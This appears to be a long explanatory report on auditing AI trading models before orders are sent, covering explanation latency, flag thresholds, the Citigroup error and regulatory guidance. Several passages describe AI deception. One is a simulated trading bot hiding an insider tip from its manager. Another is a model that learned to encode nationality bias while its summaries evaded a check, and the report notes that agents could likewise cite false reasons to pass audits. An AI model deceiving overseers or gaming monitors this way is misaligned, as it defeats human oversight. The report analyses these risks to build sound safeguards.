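Real signals don't always fade this smoothly. When several firms race to trade on an outdated quote, only the first succeeds, so a firm that is slightly late gets none of the profit. A firm can estimate how its signals fade by replaying past forecasts with added delays, much as Yu and colleagues did with delays of whole days.

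A delayed cancellation leaves a market maker's old quote open to anyone who wants to trade against it, so a firm would probably have to let cancellations through without an audit. That would also let a spoofing program cancel its orders freely.

### How long the explainers take

The time needed to compute Shapley values depends mostly on how many times the method runs the model. KernelSHAP may try 2,000 subsets of the inputs and, for each one, fill in the left-out inputs from 100 rows of real data, which requires 200,000 runs. The explanation takes 2 seconds if each run takes 10 microseconds, and more than three minutes if each run takes a millisecond.

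Published times for KernelSHAP vary accordingly. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) reports 6 to 26 milliseconds on an electricity dataset, with only 10 to 50 queries to the model. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) reports 60 to 280 milliseconds on two small datasets, with 2,000 sets of inputs. *FastSHAP* (2021) reports 27 to 65 seconds per image for an image classifier.

Wang and colleagues timed SHAP on the 81 artificial datasets they built to test it. On a server with 80 processor cores, running up to 30 processes at once, each explanation took about 30 seconds for boosted trees and about 90 seconds for a mixture of model types. The SHAP calculations took 27.6 days in total. LIME took about 0.1 seconds per explanation on the same server.

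Explaining a boosted-tree forecast can take far less than thirty seconds. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) reports that TreeSHAP explained a forecast in 0.6 to 3 milliseconds with 100 baseline rows, and that the time grew in proportion to the number of rows. A firm with a tree model could therefore use a smaller baseline to save time, although its choice of rows would then matter more.

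Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a model called ShapPFN that produces its own Shapley values along with each prediction. KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds to explain 50 cases from a dataset, while ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds. Two slow datasets account for much of KernelSHAP's average. Its median time was 114 seconds, and ShapPFN was about 1,400 times faster by geometric mean. ShapPFN's values closely matched KernelSHAP's, but the comparison covered only datasets with 11 or fewer columns because KernelSHAP was too slow for wider ones.

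*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) tests a forecasting model called SHAPformer on electricity demand. SHAPformer can make a forecast with some of its inputs missing, so it doesn't need substitute values. It also treats related inputs as groups, such as all the readings from one day. On real data, an explanation took 0.60 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard SHAP method applied to an ordinary Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models.

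| Method | Task and hardware | Average time per explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Boosted trees, artificial data; 80-core server | About 30 s | Wang and colleagues |
| SHAP | Mixed models, artificial data; 80-core server | About 90 s | Wang and colleagues |
| TreeSHAP | Tree models, 100 baseline rows | 0.0006–0.003 s | *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* |
| Exact Shapley values | Two small datasets | 0.15–7.4 s | *Shaping Up SHAP* |
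| KernelSHAP | Image classifiers; 8 processor cores and one V100 graphics card | 27–65 s | *FastSHAP* |
| FastSHAP | Same classifiers and hardware | 0.0024 s | *FastSHAP* |
| KernelSHAP | 14 small datasets | 12.2 s (610 s for 50 cases) | Sena and Azevedo |
| ShapPFN | Same datasets | 0.0012 s (0.06 s for 50 cases) | Sena and Azevedo |
| Permutation SHAP | Electricity demand, artificial and real data | 1,124 s and 484 s | Hertel and colleagues |
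| SHAPformer | Same data | 21.9 s and 0.60 s | Hertel and colleagues |

The times in the table come from different tasks and machines, so they don't rank the methods. The figures for FastSHAP and ShapPFN are also batch times divided by the number of cases. A trading firm often needs one explanation at a time, and ShapPFN might take nearly as long for one case as for 50. Even at 0.06 seconds, an explanation would be fast enough for the three-second cryptocurrency forecast, but far too slow for a race between market makers.

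### The cost of reading a language model

Reading activations takes little computation by comparison. A language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. If the model keeps 4,096 activations per token at each layer, a linear probe on one layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or 8,192 operations per token, about half a millionth of the number the model performs.

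An autoencoder takes more computation. With 65,536 features, its encoder has 65,536 × 4,096 weights, about 268 million, and needs two operations per weight. That adds 3.4 percent to the model's computation if the firm reads one layer, and 107 percent if it reads every layer of a 32-layer model. A checker who only needs to see the features can skip the decoder, which would take as much computation as the encoder.

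These estimates include only arithmetic, and moving the activations to a separate program could take longer. Finding which features influenced the decision also takes more computation. The sensitivities Chen and colleagues calculated require a backward pass through the model, which typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

Writing a rationale also adds time if the model would otherwise have given only the order. At 50 tokens a second, a 200-token rationale takes 4 seconds, which costs 1.45 of the 6 basis points when the half-life is ten seconds. Testing the rationale takes longer. The earlier test of the earnings used 20 runs with each of three prompts. If each run took 0.7 seconds, all 60 would take 42 seconds when run one after another.

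### Faster models and worse trades

A firm could free time for an audit by speeding up the model. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the trade-off between speed and accuracy using HFTBench, a simulation in which language models trade Nvidia and Amazon shares on data from 5 August 2024. Each agent starts with $10,000 and receives new market data every second. When the gap between the buying and selling prices is wide enough, the agents decide whether to trade, and the simulated exchange gives better prices to those that respond faster.

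The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters. They stored the models' numbers with fewer bits, which made the models faster but can also make their answers worse.

| Model | Precision | Average time to decide | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 16-bit | 1.302 s | 17.20% |
| 14 billion | 8-bit | 0.801 s | 23.14% |
| 14 billion | 8-bit, with 20% of layers in 4-bit | 0.713 s | 26.52% |
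| 14 billion | 8-bit, with 40% of layers in 4-bit | 0.623 s | 12.93% |
| 7 billion | 16-bit | 0.619 s | −3.28% |
| 7 billion | 8-bit | 0.394 s | −12.94% |

Compression made the larger model faster, which helped until it damaged the model's decisions. The model earned nothing with 60 percent or more of its layers in 4-bit. The smaller model was faster but lost money.

An audit that added half a second to the 8-bit version of the larger model would make it about as slow as the 16-bit version, which earned 6 percentage points less. At that rate, a delay of 0.178 seconds would lower the return by about 2 points. Converting 40 percent of the layers to 4-bit saves that much time but lowers the return by 10 points. In this simulation, a firm would do better to accept the delay than to compress the model that far. Compression also alters the activations, so the firm would have to retest any probe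 it trained on the uncompressed model.

The returns are weak evidence about real markets because they come from two shares on one day, and the penalty for slowness is a rule of the simulation. Despite the benchmark's name, a model that takes 0.7 seconds is far too slow for high-frequency trading, where Aquilina and colleagues measured winning margins in millionths of a second.

### Ways to save time

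A firm that can afford extra machines can run much of the audit in parallel. The 60 runs of the earnings test don't depend on one another, so 60 copies of the model could finish them in about 0.7 seconds. The firm can split up many of KernelSHAP's model runs in the same way. The audit still can't finish sooner than its slowest run, and the firm has to keep the extra machines ready for when many orders arrive together.

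The firm could also start trading while the explanation is still running. If an execution algorithm sends 300 child orders over a day, a 90-second audit of the parent order would finish after the first one, when the fund had bought €10,000 of the planned €3 million. The firm could no longer stop that first child order. This may be acceptable for an ordinary forecasting error, but if the reason for the trade is a leaked memo, even one child order could be illegal. If the whole order executes at once, the audit would finish too late to stop any of it.

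Computing explanations in advance works only for models with few inputs. If a model has 10 inputs and the firm divides each into 5 levels, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one millisecond each, the firm could explain them all in 2.7 hours. At 30 seconds each, it would need about nine years on one machine. With 40 inputs, the number of combinations has 28 digits. The stored explanations would also be approximate, because actual market inputs rarely match the chosen levels exactly.

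A learned explainer does most of its computation during training, before there is a trade to explain. FastSHAP, for example, is a network that learns to estimate another model's Shapley values. *FastSHAP* reports training times of 2.4 to 11.6 hours, depending on the dataset. Compared with running KernelSHAP, the network had saved that much time after explaining about 135 images on one dataset and 1,500 on the other. A firm that sends thousands of orders a day would soon make up the training time too. But the explainer only estimates the values, and it could be least accurate in market conditions that were rare in its training data.

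Models with built-in explanations have other drawbacks. SHAPformer took roughly ten times as long to train as an ordinary Transformer, and its forecast errors were about 1 percent larger. Much of its speed in producing explanations comes from grouping the inputs. When Hertel and colleagues applied similar groups to the ordinary Transformer, explanations became about 140 times faster without any new model. A trading firm could group prices, news and company accounts, but the attribution wouldn't show which price in a group was out of date.

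ShapPFN seems to lose little accuracy by comparison. In one test, Sena and Azevedo used disguised stock-market data from the hedge fund Numerai. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, ShapPFN scored 0.566 and a similar model without built-in explanations scored 0.568. They checked the explanations against KernelSHAP only on other datasets.

The simplest way to save time on large orders is to audit only the parent order. At 90 seconds per audit, a firm would need seven and a half hours of computing to audit 300 child orders, but only 90 seconds to audit the parent. From the parent audit, the firm would learn why the fund wanted the shares, but not why the execution algorithm sent a particular child order. Such an audit would have missed the fault in Knight's router, so the firm would still need the running-total checks that ESMA recommends.

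When there isn't time to audit even the parent order, the firm can audit the strategy before it runs. This suits the simple rules on an FPGA, because a checker can read the whole rule beforehand and the chip then only has to apply it. The firm could also record which rule produced each order, which would give a faithful reason for every order. For a large neural network, approving the strategy amounts to ordinary validation, which can't explain the next order. In both cases the firm doesn't check individual trades, so an approved rule could still act on a wrong price.

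### Queues, storage and retraining

An audit that is fast on average can be slow when the market is busy. Deutsche Börse describes the same problem in its own system. During short bursts, messages can arrive faster than the exchange can process them, so a queue forms and firms wait longer to place or withdraw orders.

If an explainer takes one millisecond per order and 200 orders arrive at once, the last explanation is ready after 200 milliseconds. If the expected gain has a half-life of 100 milliseconds at that moment, the last order loses three-quarters of it.

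In practice, a variable delay is worse than a constant delay with the same average, although the formula alone implies otherwise because the loss levels off as the delay grows. The longest delays come when many programs are reacting to the same event, which is probably also when their signals fade fastest. The firm therefore has to set a time limit and decide what to do with orders whose explanations are late. Blocking them could stop most trading in a busy market, while sending them would mean fewer audits during the most unusual moments of the day than at any other time.

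The explanations would be easy to store. The London races came from a dataset of 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from NBER, a US economics institute. That is about 51 million messages a day from all firms together. Storing 40 Shapley values of 4 bytes each for every message would take about 8 gigabytes a day.

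Activations are much larger. At 2 bytes per number, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces 262 kilobytes of them per token, or 2.6 gigabytes for one decision with a 10,000-token prompt. Saving one layer would take 82 megabytes, and saving only a probe's score would take almost no space. Fu recommends logging an agent's prompts, the documents it retrieved and its calls to other programs. These logs take little space, and the firm could use them to recompute the activations later if it had also kept the exact version of the model.

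After the trading model is retrained, a separately trained explainer such as FastSHAP would keep describing the old model until the firm retrained the explainer too. That would be practical for a model that changes weekly but not for one that changes every hour. The firm can catch some mismatches quickly by checking that the Shapley values add up to the right total. Wrong values can still add up correctly, so the firm should also compare a sample of them with results from a slower method. Probes and autoencoders need the same care, given the unstable features Han and Qu found. TreeSHAP avoids most of this work because it calculates attributions directly from the current trees, although the firm still has to keep the baseline data up to date.

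## Deciding when an explanation should stop a trade

Once an explanation is ready, the firm needs a rule for using it to decide what to do with the order. The firm can send the order, reject it, or hold it while a person or a slower test checks the reason. The proposed sale of 50,000 shares at $40, with an expected gain of 6 basis points, or $1,200, illustrates three possible rules.

### Three possible rules

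The simplest rule is a list of forbidden inputs and reasons. Suppose the list includes confidential memos. If the auditor removes a memo from the agent's input and the agent no longer sells, the checker rejects the sale. The checker doesn't consider the expected profit, because the firm has decided in advance that no profit excuses this reason. But the rule catches only what someone thought to list, and an agent could get the same information from a permitted source, such as a colleague's summary of the memo.

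A firm could instead compare the reasons for each order with the model's usual pattern. Suppose recent prices normally supply 60 percent of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but only 5 percent of today's. That is 5.5 standard deviations below normal, so the checker holds the order and looks at what supplied the rest. This could catch a fault that nobody anticipated, but it is a weak reason to reject a trade, because markets change and an unusual reason may be a good one. Since nearly all of a firm's orders are good, holding the most unusual 1 percent also means holding roughly 1 percent of the good ones. The check will also miss a fault that the model has had since its first order, because that fault is part of the usual pattern.

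The remaining option is to hold any order for which a probe's score exceeds a threshold. A probe trained to detect the use of confidential memos might give the sale a score of 0.9. If its scores are calibrated, the agent used such memos for about 90 percent of the orders that score 0.9. As *To do or not to do* (2021) notes, a threshold based on costs requires calibrated probabilities, but many scores only rank cases from less to more suspicious, so 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90 percent chance that the agent used the memo.

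A firm could combine the rules by rejecting orders with a forbidden reason and holding those with an unusual pattern or a high score. The number of orders held would depend mostly on how rare bad trades are.

### How often a flag is right

The figures in this table are illustrative and assume a detector that flags 90 percent of bad orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones. That false-alarm rate is close to that of the probe Google DeepMind selected for detecting cyberattack requests, which wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts.

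| | Child orders | Parent orders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders in a day | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Bad orders | 10 | 1 |
| Bad orders flagged, on average | 9 | 0.9 |
| Good orders flagged, on average | About 10,000 | About 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.09% | 31% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but its flags are far less reliable for child orders because only one in 100,000 is bad, compared with one in 200 parent orders. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise argues that when computer break-ins are rare, the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of software that detects them. For half of its flags on child orders to be right, the trading detector could wrongly flag only 9 good child orders a day, or 0.0009 percent of them. Axelsson warns that the rate a detector needs may sometimes be too low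 to achieve.

Rarity also changes the meaning of a probe's score. A researcher might train the probe on equal numbers of good and bad trades, although bad trades are much rarer in practice. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a formula for correcting this, which is equivalent to:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (actual odds of a bad trade / odds in the training data)

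A calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the trade is bad. The odds in the training data are 1 to 1, but the actual odds for a parent order are 1 to 199. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3 percent. For a child order, the probability is 0.009 percent. The correction assumes that good and bad trades each resemble those in the training data and that only their proportions have changed.

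A firm can also wait for more evidence before it stops an order. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting. A trading firm could count the flags within each parent order and stop the parent at the tenth. A good parent order with 300 child orders would produce about 3 false flags, and this rule would interrupt about one such order in a thousand, provided that the false flags are independent. If every child order were bad, the tenth flag would come after about 11 of them.

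Counting flags works for faults that repeat. In May 2021, according to the PRA, a client's order at Citigroup for a single share generated 1,066,493 child orders, about 600 a second, after a software bug disabled the check for duplicates. Counting would miss ten bad orders scattered among different parent orders.

### When a hold is worth its cost

The firm may be right to act on flags even if most of them are wrong. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction, even though it is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more.

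Let p be the probability that a trade is bad, L the loss the firm avoids by stopping a bad trade, and c the cost of delaying a good one. Sending the order has an expected cost of p × L. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, assuming that the review is free and always reaches the right answer. The firm should hold the order when:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (L + c) > c, so the rule is:

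hold if p > c / (L + c)

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) applies the same formula to decisions such as detecting fraud, where missing a bad case is worse than raising a false alarm.

Suppose each of the 200 parent orders is worth $2 million and a bad one would lose 1 percent, or $20,000. If the signal half-life is ten minutes, a two-minute review costs 0.78 basis points, or $156. The firm should hold an order for review when its chance of being bad exceeds 156 / 20,156, or about 0.8 percent. It should therefore hold flagged orders, which have a 31 percent chance of being bad, and send unflagged ones, which have a chance of about 0.05 percent. On an average day, the holds would avoid $18,000 in losses and cost about $310 in delays.

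Suppose each child order is worth $10,000, with the same percentage costs. A bad order loses $100 and a delay costs 78 cents, so the threshold is again about 0.8 percent. But a flagged child order has only a 0.09 percent chance of being bad, so the firm should send it despite the flag. Holding all the flagged child orders would avoid $900 in losses but cost about $7,800 in delays.

The answer changes if a bad child order could do much more damage. If each one were part of a manipulation scheme and would cost the firm $100,000 in fines and legal fees, the threshold would fall below 0.001 percent and the firm should hold every flagged order. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take people about 334 hours a day. A second automatic check with the same error rates could cut the flags to about 8 bad orders and 100 good ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. They might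 not be, because an unusual market could cause errors in both.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes using a separate threshold for each case when costs differ. If a signal fades so fast that a hold loses the whole $1,200 gain, the threshold for the parent order rises to 5.7 percent. The corrected probe score of 4.3 percent would then be too low to justify a hold, though a flag still would.

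Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A firm might count a bad trade as a $20,000 loss if it goes ahead and as a $20,000 gain if the audit stops it. That counts the same money twice and roughly halves the threshold. The firm can avoid this mistake by measuring every outcome from its position before it sends the order.

Reviews also cost money and reviewers make mistakes, and Singh and colleagues include both in their calculations. If a review costs r in staff time and the reviewer lets through a fraction e of the bad trades, the rule becomes:

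hold if p > (c + r) / ((1 − e) × L + c)

If staff time costs $10 and the reviewer misses half the bad trades, the threshold for holding the parent order rises from 0.8 to 1.6 percent, but the flagged parent orders are still worth holding. This calculation doesn't account for good trades that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

### Why labelled failures are scarce

These calculations assume the firm knows how accurate its detector is. To measure that, it needs past trades that someone has reliably labelled as well or badly reasoned, and profits and losses are poor labels.

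Suppose well-reasoned trades gain 6 basis points on average, with a standard deviation of 100 and a bell-shaped distribution. About 48 percent of them lose money. If badly reasoned trades lose 100 basis points on average, with the same spread, 84 percent of them lose money. Among the 200 parent orders, about 95 well-reasoned ones and at most one badly reasoned one lose money, so at most about 1 percent of the losing trades were badly reasoned. A detector trained to recognise losing trades would mostly learn to detect bad luck, and it would approve the sale based on the stolen memo because that trade makes money.

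Research on deception has a similar problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of AI deception that they can label with confidence. One doubtful case is the 2023 insider-trading simulation, where the prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. Because of this role, a model that hides the insider tip may be trying to deceive its manager or may be playing a character, and researchers can't tell which from the transcript alone.

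A trading firm has a somewhat easier question to answer, since it can rerun the model without the tip to see whether the tip caused the order, whatever the model intended. Labelling trades by reading the model's reasoning is less reliable. Smith and colleagues point out that with this method, any deception that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning gets labelled as honest. A probe trained on these labels might detect only the misconduct that a person could already find by reading the text.

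The firm can also create failures by freezing a price feed or planting a memo in a test system. It then knows what went wrong, but planted faults may not resemble the ones nobody has thought of. Small tests are also imprecise. If the detector catches 9 of 10 planted faults, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to almost 100 percent.

The shortage of labels also affects methods for choosing which cases a person should see. Singh and colleagues test one called conformal prediction, which compares a new case with labelled examples and lists the labels that fit it. The firm could approve an order if only "good" fits, reject it if only "bad" fits, and hold it if both or neither do. Neither label fits when the order is unlike both the good and the bad examples.

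Tests of the method covered 15 datasets, including card fraud, loan defaults and equipment failures, but no trading orders. The ordinary version sets one standard for all cases. It can include the correct label for 90 percent of cases overall but for fewer than 1 percent of the rare ones, because the common cases dominate the average. Setting a separate standard for each label raised the rate for rare cases by an average of 61.7 percentage points. A 90 percent guarantee for bad trades requires at least nine labelled bad trades that the firm did not use to train the detector. The guarantee also depends on future bad trades resembling those examples.

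### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

A hold stops a bad trade only if the reviewer notices what is wrong, and people can easily miss even an enormous error. In May 2022, Citigroup mistakenly sold shares after a trader entered a $444 billion basket instead of a $58 million one.

According to the FCA, the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. A price feed was down, so the system priced each unit at −1. The field that the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

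A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA found that 65 of them were hard blocks, which stopped some of the individual orders. The trader overrode all the others at once without reading the whole list. They included a warning that the basket exceeded a $100 million limit, but it was at the bottom of the list and did not give the total because of the missing market data. According to the FCA, a final box displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

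Traders at the desk were used to dismissing this pop-up. After an earlier incident in November 2020, a trader said that it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether overrides were appropriate. The PRA also describes failures among the people watching the orders. A desk covering for absent colleagues did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader who entered the basket was the first to recognise the error, about 15 minutes after entering it.

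Citigroup lost $48 million, not counting the fines. If pausing to check the total had cost 1 basis point of the intended $58 million, or $5,800, then by the formula a pause was worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above about one in 8,000. The trader should therefore have paused instead of clicking through the warning, even if such warnings were nearly always false.

In a pre-action audit, a screen of 300 Shapley values could fail in the same way as the 711 warnings. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore or disable a detector. A better screen would show the size of the whole trade and the one or two reasons for the hold, and require the reviewer to respond to each. A reviewer has time to do this for about three flagged parent orders a day, but would probably start clicking through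 10,000 flagged child orders without reading them, and a larger fraction of bad trades would get past.

A hard limit can stop some errors without a reviewer. Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on the value of a whole basket, and the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Firms also have to review their thresholds. Citigroup had a control that suspended orders after a 5 percent price move. In March 2020 it raised the threshold to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the new setting until after the accident two years later. A firm could make the same mistake if it relaxes its definition of an unusual reason during a turbulent month and doesn't review the change.

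### Learning to give acceptable reasons

Once a firm approves trades based on their explanations, its models may learn to produce explanations that pass. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which one copy of a model summarised each loan application and another copy used the summary to make the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities but penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, so its decisions still depended on nationality although the summaries never mentioned it.

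Smith and colleagues think the model may have acquired a habit of writing more critically about some applicants, rather than planned to deceive anyone. The result would be the same for a firm. If training rewards a trading agent for profitable orders that get approved, the agent could learn to sell because of confidential memos but cite weak earnings as its reason.

People can also get a model past the check without training it to pass. A developer whose models keep getting held might choose a different baseline for the Shapley values, or drop the inputs that trigger the check and keep others that carry the same information. The people whose trades are under review may also be able to change the check itself. According to the PRA, traders at Citigroup made about 985 changes to a limit on the size of price quotes between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they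 did not know they needed.

A firm can keep its checks independent of training by not using their results as rewards and by having a separate team control the probe, its training examples and the thresholds. The model would then have no direct incentive to satisfy the checks. Some researchers have instead proposed using deception detectors during training to make models more honest. A firm that does this should not rely on the same detector to approve trades, because the model may have learned to avoid detection rather than to be honest.

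The check is hard to keep independent, because a firm also learns from it when choosing between models. Suppose a probe misses a given faulty model 10 percent of the time. If developers build 20 faulty versions and submit them one by one until one passes, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, assuming the results are independent. The firm would then have a faulty model that the probe misses, even though it trained none of the versions against the probe.

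The firm can reduce this risk by limiting how often developers see the results and by keeping another check that nobody uses to choose between models. If that check finds a fault and the developers retrain the model until it passes, the firm needs a new check. Tests that change the inputs, for example by removing the memo, are harder for a model to pass through its written explanation alone.

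## What regulators require and what firms are able to inspect

A firm can hold suspicious orders and test its models' reasons without a regulator telling it to. European and American supervisors expect firms to understand their trading models in general, but neither ESMA's 2026 guidance on testing and AI nor the new US guidance on banks' models calls for a reason for each order before the firm sends it. Rules elsewhere may require more.

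### Explaining a system and explaining an order

The order limits in RTS 6, the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, apply regardless of the reason for an order. According to ESMA, Article 2 of the regulation also requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its trading algorithms operate, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. ESMA concludes that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

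A pre-action audit needs a local explanation, which covers the specific trade, but a general understanding of the model is only a global one. A compliance officer could have a general understanding if she knew that the model forecasts returns from prices, company accounts and news, and that recent prices usually count for most. She wouldn't need to know why it proposed selling 50,000 shares at $40 today.

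Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the directive behind it, specifically addresses AI, so ESMA's demand for explainable algorithms is its interpretation of a rule about staff knowledge. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

The EU rules are more specific about testing. Firms must approve every material change to an algorithm, record it with the time it was made, and retest the algorithm afterwards. ESMA suggests that they consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component, replace a data feed or start trading a new type of security. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if each weekly retraining makes a model's average position 2 percent larger, no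 single update looks important, but after a year the positions are 2.8 times as large. To catch this, the firm has to compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not with last week's.

The firm could compare average attributions in the same way to see whether the model has gradually shifted from relying on company accounts to relying on news. This would be a good use of interpretability within the existing rules, although it couldn't stop an individual order.

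ESMA also wants supervisors to be able to link disorderly or abusive trading to the strategy responsible. A firm can make that possible by recording which strategy sent each order, without recording why the strategy sent it.

The EU's AI Act imposes strict obligations on AI systems it classes as high-risk. ESMA says AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside that class, but the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. A trading system that interacts directly with people may have to meet the Act's transparency requirements, which are about keeping those people informed, not justifying each trade.

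### American guidance for banks

In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not address hedge funds or independent market makers.

The guidance mentions interpretability measures as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound. Validators can examine the theory behind some models, but for others the regulators suggest that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore compute Shapley values for a forecasting model, or it could skip explanations and compare the model's forecasts with those of a simpler one. Either method would validate the model, usually before first use, rather than check an individual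 order.

The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. It covers a bank's boosted-tree forecast of a share price but not a language-model agent that proposes trading the same share, even though only the agent writes a reason someone could check. The bank has to choose its own controls for the agent.

A bank that departs from the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

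### How closely a person has to watch

In May 2026, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets (IOSCO, 2026). It covers everything from older machine learning to agents, including the systems that the American guidance leaves out. It helps supervisors examine a firm's governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping. The tools are non-binding and include sample questions for supervisors to ask, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026).

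*What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms* (2026), by the software vendor ipushpull, lists four levels of human oversight from the toolkit. The vendor sells a product built around the same levels. The table applies them to the sale of 50,000 shares.

| Level | What happens to the sale |
|---|---|
| Human-in-control | A person decides to sell, and AI plays no active role |
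| Human-in-the-loop | The model proposes the sale and waits for a person to approve it |
| Human-on-the-loop | The model sells while a person monitors it and can step in |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The model sells, and nobody reviews the sale in real time |

These levels describe how much a person takes part, not what the person knows. A trader who approves the sale after seeing only its size and price is in the loop but has not done a pre-action audit. A program could do one with nobody in the loop, for example by rerunning the model without a leaked memo. A supervisor judging whether approval is a meaningful check therefore also has to ask what the approver sees.

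In her June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). She suggested that regulators may need more sophisticated ways to govern agents and hold firms accountable.

Breeden's main concern about trading agents is that many could respond alike to the same trigger and worsen a market fall. Audits inside individual firms would probably miss this. Suppose 50 funds use similar agents, and all propose selling a share after the same bad news. Each agent's explanation could be true, specific and lawful, so each fund's checker would approve that fund's sale. The danger comes from the number of funds selling at once, which none of the checkers can see. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International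 Settlements on simulations to find out which aspects of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of switches that limit or stop trading across a market.

The UK's FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA proposed no new rules but expects firms to make sure that decisions can be explained and that human oversight is more than a formality. It found that some firms had deployed AI tools before establishing clear governance, which left no clear route for challenging decisions. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail, but wants consumers to understand the AI's role and limitations.

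Much of this concerns retail customers, so it is a weak guide to what the FCA would ask about a fund's trading model. According to Mondaq's *FCA Launches Review About How AI Will Reshape Retail Financial Services*, the FCA's wider review of advanced AI excludes wholesale markets, which the regulator is studying separately, partly through live tests with firms.

Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, is more explicit about timing. Under its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026), firms should be able to explain AI-assisted decisions "if asked", to a degree that reflects the risk and complexity. A firm could meet this standard by saving the model's inputs and running its tests the next day, which is far easier than explaining a trade in time to stop it.

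The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). It is unclear whether an order would count as a near-miss if a firm stopped it because the model's reason for it was bad. If it did, and the FCA shared anonymised cases, firms building audits could eventually have more of the labelled failures they need to measure how well their detectors work.

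### What firms run today

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 percent used AI. Most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey, and Legal 500 notes that these findings do not describe the whole sector.

Among the firms that completed the full survey, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 percent of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Fewer than 10 percent expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments. If both figures refer to the 105 firms, the first is about two firms and the second at most ten. The survey covers financial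 services in general, so it reveals little about specialist trading firms.

In the 2024 edition, nearly half of the firms using AI reported only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The finding predates most of the growth in agents and is not specific to trading models, but these firms would have struggled to explain individual decisions by systems they only partly understood.

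For *AI in Trading* (2026), FMSB, an industry body for wholesale markets, drew on discussions with its members. It found that firms most often use AI in small modules, such as a volume forecast that feeds into a conventional execution algorithm. As far as FMSB knew, firms were not using generative AI directly in trading.

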